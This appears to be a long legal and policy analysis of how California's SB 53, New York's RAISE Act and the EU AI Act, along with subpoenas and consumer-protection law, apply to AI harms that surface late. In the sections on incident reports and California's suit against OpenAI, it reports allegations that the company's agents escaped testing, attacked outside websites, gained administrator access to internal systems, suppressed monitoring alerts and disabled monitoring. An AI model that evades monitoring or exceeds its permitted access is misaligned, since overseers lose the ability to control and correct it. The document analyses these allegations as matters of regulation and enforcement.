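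The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act gives private people no right to sue over a violation. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. That argument could help a developer defend against an injured person's lawsuit, but not against a penalty action, where the state has to prove only the breach.

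### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts the main safety duties in the law itself. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

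The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains most of the detail needed to apply a duty to "mitigate" risk. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs its safety chapter commits to writing and implementing a safety framework, keeping it up to date, and giving the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Signatories to the chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

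Signing the Code changes how a developer proves that it complies with the Act. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code, while a non-signatory must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties by other adequate means. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may ask non-signatories more questions. It must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and the legal infringement is still a breach of the Act, not of the Code. A signatory that ignored its framework would lose its easiest way of proving compliance, but the Commission would still have to show which duty in the Act the company had broken.

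The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Developers have a right to be heard before any fine, so a fine within the first four months would be surprising. Early enforcement is more likely to be requests for documents, which outsiders may never hear about.

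The three laws compare as follows:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | The same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Effect of breaking one's own framework | A violation in itself | A violation in itself | Evidence that the developer broke a duty in the Act |
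| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office as regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |

### What changes for harm that appears late

All three laws let the enforcer act on a breach alone, without proving harm or causation. No one has shown that the lack of a safeguard in GPT-5.3-Codex hurt anyone, but California's attorney general could seek a penalty for it using the framework, the system card and the release date as evidence, and could have sued in the week of the release.

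Acting early can reduce the penalty under the American laws, because its size depends on the severity of the violation. Before any harm appears, the developer can argue that its breach was a technicality. If the state waits until people are hurt, it can show how serious the breach was, but the developer will then dispute whether the breach contributed to the injuries. Neither law defines severity. A court could reasonably measure it by the risk the developer took, and the developer's own threshold for requiring the missing safeguard would help show how large that risk was. The state could then seek a high penalty before anyone is hurt.

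### Where the duty falls short

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 does not "prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company could cover all ten subjects but commit to little on any of them, and the duty to follow its framework would then require little of it. This is less of a problem in the EU, because a weak framework does not release a developer from its duties under the AI Act.

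Most harm to ordinary users falls outside the American laws. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, the deaths would be separate events rather than a "single incident", and encouraging self-harm is not obviously one of the listed kinds of conduct. The laws therefore exclude, almost by definition, slow harms spread across many people, which are the most likely to surface late. The EU's wider definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects on public health that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover a model's effect on vulnerable users.

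A developer might choose to cover such harms in its framework, as OpenAI did with harmful manipulation to satisfy the European Code. It is unclear whether California could penalize a breach of that part. SB 53 penalizes failure to comply with a "frontier AI framework", but defines the term as protocols for catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that the rest of the document is voluntary. The state's best reply would be that the company published one framework and the law required the company to follow it, but the definition favours the developer.

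SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit of whether a developer followed its framework, although the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's allegations, which rest largely on OpenAI's own system cards, support this prediction. The European Code goes further and generally requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. However, the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

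The American penalties apply "per violation", but neither statute defines a violation. A developer that releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it available for 90 days may have committed one violation or 90. The same omission might also lead to a second violation if the system card wrongly said that the company had followed its framework. If a court accepted three allegations against a developer, about as many as the Midas Project has made against OpenAI, and counted each once, the maximum penalty would be $3 million in California and $7 million under New York's scale. If the court counted by the day, a single 90-day breach could cost up to $90 million in California.

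Under the same New York Act, a developer can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. A developer accused of breaking its framework would argue that if lawmakers had wanted daily penalties for that too, they would have written them in. That is a good argument, so enforcers should probably plan on the lower count until a court decides otherwise.

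Both states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer that used less to build an equally dangerous model would not need a framework for it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Whether flexible rules are strong enough

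The slogan for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, in 2024. The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote for the Carnegie Endowment. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials can then check the companies' claims and write better rules later. One of the co-authors now works at Anthropic and one of the report's advisers at OpenAI, though these affiliations don't refute the argument.

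Like Dean Ball's similar defence, the argument is convincing on technical thresholds, but less convincing as a defence of SB 53 as enacted, which relies much more on trust than on verification. Auditing whether a company ran the tests it promised would still allow the choice of tests to change. Ziosi and co-authors accept part of this, since they want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

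Critics say disclosure was too weak a tool from the start. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom himself as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. The critics are right that SB 53 could not by itself stop a company with a weak framework from releasing a dangerous model. But it gave the public the documents on which most of the criticism of OpenAI rests. So far, its disclosure requirements have worked better than its requirement that companies follow their frameworks, which needs an enforcer who can see more than the company chose to publish.

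Audits would not fix the problem of empty frameworks that Gallagher raised unless some authority also set minimum content for them. New York's new office could do that by regulation, so its first rules matter more than the higher penalty.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

California said that the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Lawmakers had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in 2025, so that most kinds require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

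OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. The proposal would not have helped users harmed by a chatbot. It would have changed the nature of SB 53, because the state would have prescribed the same precaution for every covered developer instead of holding each to its own plan.

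Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, warned that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for them, though he added that the protections may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The disadvantage to smaller rivals would be small if the new duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's framework duty does, but it would be a real concern if lawmakers extended the duties to smaller companies.

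No amendment appears to have followed OpenAI's request, which came ten days before the deadline for California's legislature to pass bills that year. In November, Ziosi still listed better incident information among the things California needed to secure.

Under SB 53, developers must comply with their frameworks whether or not an incident was reportable, and those frameworks have to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. If OpenAI's framework required safeguards that were missing in July, the state could seek a penalty for that failure even though OpenAI had no duty to report the hack. Constantin, relaying Politico, therefore goes too far in writing that the hack fell outside the law's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules.

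### Federal preemption

A federal law could displace all the state duties. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it gives way if it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Such a contract might therefore narrow what California can enforce against the developer, even if Congress passes no law.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and more states have been moving toward laws like California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

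In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. A press release on Capitol Releases says the new bill narrows the draft's preemption and would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state" patchwork, according to a statement from Obernolte's office.

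The FRONTIER Act's audits would fill a gap in SB 53. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill would still override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The lack of a reporting channel is a serious omission because employees tend to learn of a breach early.

Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care would hold a developer to a standard it did not write, so a company could no longer protect itself by promising little. But an enforcer would have to prove what reasonable care required, which is usually harder than proving that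 a company broke its own rule.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

The wording of any preemption clause would matter a great deal for harm that appears late. Suppose Congress suspended state framework laws for three years, and a breach from the second year came to light in the fifth. The state law would be back in force, but it might not cover conduct during the suspension. Unless the federal law itself required developers to follow their frameworks during those years, or expressly preserved state claims, the developer might never have to answer for the breach under either law.

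## Duties to disclose incidents and hand over evidence

Even where the law still covers an old breach, an enforcer needs records to prove it, and the developer holds most of them, including test results, logs of what its models did inside the company, and staff messages about whether a safeguard was ready. A family may find a relative's chats on a phone, but the phone won't show whether the company's filters flagged those chats or how the model behaved with thousands of other users.

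The main ways to get this evidence are:

| Route | Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Only yearly summaries |
| RAISE Act report, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably only summaries |
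| EU incident report | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No |
| Federal notification demand | Any incident | The federal government | Immediately | Unclear |
| Subpoena or civil investigative demand | An authority's suspicion | That authority | Set in the demand, often renegotiated | Only what later appears in court |
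| Discovery | A lawsuit | The other side's lawyers | Set by the court | Partly |
| Employee disclosure | A reasonable belief in a danger or violation | An authority or a manager | None | Only if the authority acts |
| Outside audit | A pledge, a contract or the EU Code | The company, sometimes a regulator | Varies | Only if the company publishes it |

### Incident reports

SB 53's deadlines start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that monitors badly therefore has longer to report, because it discovers incidents later. According to the complaint by the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only when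 Hugging Face told it days later.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

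A disclosure from October 2026 might fit the fourth kind. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports the state's account that OpenAI had found its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The developer is the first to judge whether that materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI filed a report, outsiders would not know, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must instead send the legislature an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

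New York will require all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, to report incidents to its Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a 72-hour deadline in the original Act, and the final version keeps it. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. These details are too little to prove a breach, but the regulator can use them to decide what to ask for next. Members of the public may also file reports, so a company that detects an attack before the developer does could report it.

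The European rules cover more than SB 53. The AI Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly", so a single suicide could qualify. Once a signatory to the Code of Practice learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Signatories also agree to monitor their models after release and to keep records of incidents for at least five years. SB 53 lets large developers decide how much to monitor, and only requires their frameworks to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

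In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and remediate incidents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, describes this as a response to what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. A task force cannot by itself create a legal duty for private companies, because that requires a statute or a rule made under one. Companies that want to keep government contracts may comply anyway, but an enforcer could not rely on being able to penalize a company that failed to report an incident.

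### Subpoenas and civil investigative demands

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and a civil investigative demand is the FTC's equivalent. With either one, the authority chooses the subject and can ask about years of conduct, whether or not the developer decided that an event was reportable.

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), contains 16 requests under the state's deceptive-practices law. The requests cover everything relating to the July attack, records of any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, and notes that models apparently left for future versions of themselves.

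Several of the subpoena's instructions deal with evidence that may disappear. OpenAI must preserve relevant documents and report any loss at once. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. It must produce earlier versions of documents along with the current ones, and list anything it withholds as legally privileged. The subpoena refers to OpenAI's blog post on the attack "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", so a later edit could not change what the request covers.

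One request is for OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. That would lead investigators to the best witnesses. It would also make the company compile a list of its internal critics, so the state should be ready to protect those employees.

The FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi's source said they covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and that the agency also planned to make top executives testify. The FTC can use the marketing materials to compare what a company told customers with its incident records.

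### What California obtained from OpenAI

California's investigation shows the limits of a subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject more broadly, as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* adds that the state wanted more detail on the models' security and the risks they pose.

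The state sued less than seven weeks later. It says that apart from public information and blog posts, it had received redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. It also says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena, as quoted in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

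According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, the public knew of about a third.

The gap does not by itself show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, since according to the state even the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold. The count also leaves out how serious each incident was, so an agent that briefly reached the internet might count the same as one that broke into a government database. Duball reports that OpenAI had sent 100 incident notices to outside organisations by 30 September, but the two figures can't be compared because one incident can affect several organisations or none.

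OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes the company's list: a technical report, a separate independent report, notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying and disclosing more cases of misalignment. OpenAI also said that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had found, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general.

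That reply shows OpenAI disclosed a good deal, but it does not explain the difference between 80 and 27 or why the state received so little. The state may have received little for an innocent reason, since companies often negotiate the scope of a broad subpoena and deliver documents in batches over months. Seven weeks is early to call a response final. But a list of known incidents with dates and short descriptions should not take months, and OpenAI evidently had enough of a list to count the incidents. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get that list, because a judge can now order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it if it refuses.

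### Lawsuits, employees and auditors

Private claimants get documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material the other requests. They usually have to persuade a court not to dismiss the case first, which is hard when they need the documents to work out what went wrong. Judges can also limit requests that cost too much for what the case is worth, and they often let companies mark documents confidential. One family's lawyers may therefore find proof of a defect that affects millions of users but be unable to tell anyone until the material comes out in court. European courts can also order disclosure, under rules linked to the burden of proving causation.

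Employees can reveal a breach much earlier. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those staff report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who works on how a chatbot responds to distressed teenagers may fall outside these protections, since neither the job nor the danger fits the Act's definitions. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer if they reported a suspected legal violation to a government agency.

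Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on who receives it. Duball relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that were reviewing the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The firings are hard to judge without knowing what the employees shared. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom staff may safely report, so an employee who thinks an auditor is missing something important should also report it to the attorney general.

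An auditor can often see more than a regulator, and sooner, because the company has agreed to give it access. In return, the company usually decides what the auditor sees and whether anyone else reads the result. If the company commissions the review through its lawyers, it may also claim that the findings are privileged. Courts don't always accept that claim. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. Auditors also keep their own copies of documents. Curi reports that the FTC planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, which could give the agency evidence without the developer's cooperation.

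An audit would be more useful for enforcement if the auditor could choose its own samples, interview staff without managers present, and report serious findings directly to a regulator. The September accord required none of this. Duball reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the signatories would have to make their commitments more specific.

### Harm that no single event reveals

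Reporting rules for frontier AI are mostly written for sudden disasters. They depend on someone at the company noticing an event, recognising it as serious, and knowing when it began. This pattern fits a cyberattack but not a gradual rise in self-harm among a chatbot's users.

Suppose 10 million Americans talk to a chatbot for hours every day. At the general American suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the risk by a tenth, there would be another 140 deaths. A doctor or relative looking at any one of the 1,540 deaths could not tell whether the chatbot had caused it. The developer could investigate each death, honestly conclude that it had no proof its product was responsible, and report nothing.

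An increase in deaths among heavy users would be visible only in the total, and detecting it would require knowing how many heavy users there were, how many had died, and how many deaths to expect among similar people. The developer has the first number, health authorities have the second, and researchers would have to work out the third. No American law on frontier AI requires anyone to combine them.

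Authorities can use subpoenas to investigate this kind of harm because a subpoena can cover a company's practices. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI received a subpoena from several states in June 2026 and promised to respond constructively. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that New York served it on behalf of 42 states. It sought information on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how it handles health data, how ChatGPT treats minors and seniors, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Those are the right subjects to investigate, but a subpoena is a single demand from an authority that already suspects something, so detecting a slow harm in the first place takes routine monitoring.

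### How drug and device regulators find a signal

Medicine has the same problem, since many side effects look like ordinary illness. American drug manufacturers must therefore report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, whether or not they think the drug caused it. They report less urgent cases periodically. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA, which pools all the reports in one database.

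Analysts then look for drugs that appear with a particular problem unusually often. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the problem and *b* the number that do not, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 60 of 2,000 reports about a drug mention psychosis (3%), against 100 of 10,000 for other drugs (1%), the ratio is 3. A widely used rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug is at fault. News coverage can prompt many reports about one drug, and the database does not show how many people took each drug.

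Medical device rules have two features that SB 53 lacks. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, so reporting does not depend only on the manufacturer.

An AI equivalent would need clinicians, schools and crisis lines, as well as developers, to report suspected harm without waiting for a finding about its cause. Each report should record the model version, the date, roughly how long the person had used the product, and what happened, in the same terms for every company. Otherwise nobody could tell a fault in one update from a general trend. Developers would also have to supply the number of users by age and by how heavily they use the product. They can produce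 such figures. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That estimate indicates how many troubled people use the product, but it can't by itself show whether the product made them worse.

Comparing chatbots only with each other would miss a fault they share. If every large chatbot flatters its users into delusion at about the same rate, each one's ratio will be close to 1. The regulator would also need a comparison with people who use chatbots little or not at all, and a way to adjust for lonely or ill people, who may use them more.

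A public body with epidemiologists on its staff would have to do this work. The Office of Emergency Services is an odd choice, since its expertise is in disasters. A health agency would be better suited to handling harms to users, while the existing offices could keep receiving reports about cyberattacks and loss of control.

### Keeping logs and protecting users

Enforcers have reason to want chat logs kept for years, because harm can surface late. But users have good reasons to want their chats deleted. They tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and hackers, the police and divorce lawyers would find stored conversations valuable.

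The conflict came up in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this undermined its privacy promises. The general preservation duty ended that autumn, and the court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. The sample was a better answer than keeping everything, although removing names does not always hide who wrote a long, personal chat.

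American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Federal courts can impose the harshest sanctions for lost electronic records, such as telling the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that deletes chats on a fixed schedule, before anyone has complained, will therefore usually avoid sanctions. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents, but it sets no retention period for logs.

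Developers could keep the logs of internal tests for many years with little harm to anyone's privacy, because those logs record what the company's own agents did. For customers' conversations, a law could require developers to keep a small random sample, stripped of identifying details, and counts of how often safety filters were triggered. Users could keep control of the full conversations, and relatives could have a way to request them after a death.

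A retired model can also serve as evidence if the developer keeps it with its instructions and filters. An expert can later give it the same kinds of messages that users sent and see how it responds, without reading anyone's private chats. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Weights alone would not fully recreate a product, because filters and memory features also affect its answers.

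The FDA's Sentinel system lets the agency study private records without collecting them in one place. Insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the agency's queries on it, and send back mostly summary results. AI developers could do the same with conversation logs, as long as an auditor checked that they ran the queries honestly.

### Whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking

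A company that looks hard for problems will find more of them and have more to report. In its opening pages, California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission of over 80 incidents. A rival with worse monitoring might truthfully have reported five. If lawyers conclude that searching for problems creates liability, they may advise a company to run fewer tests or to keep the results out of writing.

The strength of this objection depends on who suffers the harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. Any company would want to know about that, whatever the law required. A company has much less reason to find out whether its chatbot makes some users more isolated, because the answer could only cost it money. Exempting such harms from the reporting rules would not fix this, since the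 company would still have little reason to look.

A better approach is to require developers to look for incidents. OpenAI's August proposal to California would have done this for training and evaluation, but not for harm to chatbot users. The reporting deadline could also run from when a competent developer would have discovered the incident, which would remove the advantage of poor monitoring.

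Aviation has a program that encourages reports of near misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. If a pilot files within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty for an unintentional violation. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. An AI version could waive penalties for promptly reported incidents that hurt nobody, while leaving developers fully liable for concealing incidents or for harm to other people.

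## Consumer-protection suits over misleading safety claims

Authorities can penalize a developer for a false statement about safety even if no law required it to report an incident or publish a framework. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned deceptive business practices since 1938, and every American state has a similar law. These laws cover an AI developer's help pages and advertisements, and the states suing OpenAI in 2026 have relied on them heavily.

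### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. A consumer who drew the wrong conclusion would be acting reasonably in the circumstances.
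3. The claim or omission is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices about the product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. It considers the overall impression a claim gives, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. If a company aims a product at teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable teenager would understand the claim. It presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that advertises a safety feature it never tested may break the law even if the feature works.

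The FTC can separately charge a company with unfairness. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The charge can apply to companies that promised nothing, but the FTC again faces some of the difficulty of proving harm.

The state laws follow the same pattern, and under many of them courts look to the FTC's interpretations for guidance. They differ mainly in their penalties. The usual maximum is $2,500 per violation in California, $5,000 in New Mexico and $10,000 in Florida and Texas. New Mexico and Florida reserve these penalties for wilful violations, so even if either state can prove deception from public documents, it may still need internal records to prove wilfulness and collect a penalty.

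### Why deception law suits late harm

A company commits deception as soon as it presents a misleading claim to consumers. Like other breach-based enforcement, a deception case requires no proof of injury or its cause.

California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant whose complications could appear years after surgery. The state argued that the company had concealed serious risks it knew about, and it did not have to prove that the mesh had injured particular patients. The trial judge set the penalties by counting misleading communications, at $1,250 each, and in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million. The thousands of women who sued over their own injuries had to prove that the mesh had caused those injuries.

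A harm that appears later does not prove that an earlier claim was false. Suppose a developer wrote in 2025 that its tests had found no sign of users becoming dependent on its chatbot, and researchers found such dependence in 2027. The statement may have been true at the time. The state would have to show that the company had contrary results, that its tests could not have supported the claim, or that it kept making the claim after learning it was false. A suit over a risk the company never mentioned is harder still, because an omission is deceptive only if it makes something else the company said or implied misleading.

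### Three sample statements

A suit based only on a claim like "safety is at the heart of everything we build" would probably fail. Courts call this puffery, a boast too general for a reasonable person to rely on or for anyone to check. Opinions get similar protection. "We believe this is our safest model" is deceptive only if the company doesn't believe it, or if it implies comparative tests that the company never ran. Vague language can still contribute to a misleading impression when it appears beside specific claims.

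A promise about the future, such as "outside experts will test every new model before release", is more useful to an enforcer, but it was not necessarily false when made just because the developer stops using outside experts a year later. The state has to prove that the company never intended to keep the promise, had no realistic means of keeping it, or left it on the website after abandoning it. The case therefore fails if the company really changed its plans and withdrew the promise before changing its conduct, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause development.

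That defence is weaker against people who have already acted on the promise. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information. The company later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected. The FTC treated the retroactive change as unfair. A customer who paid for a year's subscription because of a safety promise could make a similar argument if the developer dropped the promise in the second month.

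The easiest statement to enforce is a factual claim about testing, such as "in our tests, the chatbot referred 99% of users in crisis to a helpline". An investigator can ask for the tests and check the number. The FTC did roughly this in 2025 with Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing showed 53% accuracy on general text.

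Even an accurate figure can mislead if it leaves out an important condition. For example, a 99% figure might come entirely from short conversations, while the developer knows that the chatbot does much worse in long ones. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This disclosure helps OpenAI defend its later statements, but an investigator looking at earlier ones could ask when the company first knew of the weakness.

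### The states' suits over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's marketing, including assurances to parents that ChatGPT is suitable for teenagers, and contrasts it with allegations that the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made minors dependent on it. The state also disputes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", citing an international study in which chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events.

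These allegations vary in strength. The line about Ph.D. experts is close to puffery. Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but ChatGPT displays a warning that it can, beside the box where people type. A small-print warning doesn't correct a misleading headline, although a warning in that position is better than small print. Florida has a better chance with OpenAI's specific claims about parental controls, because it can test whether the controls work as described.

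Four of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The others are two counts of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The negligence and product liability counts require proof that ChatGPT caused harm, while the claim that the product's advertising was false does not.

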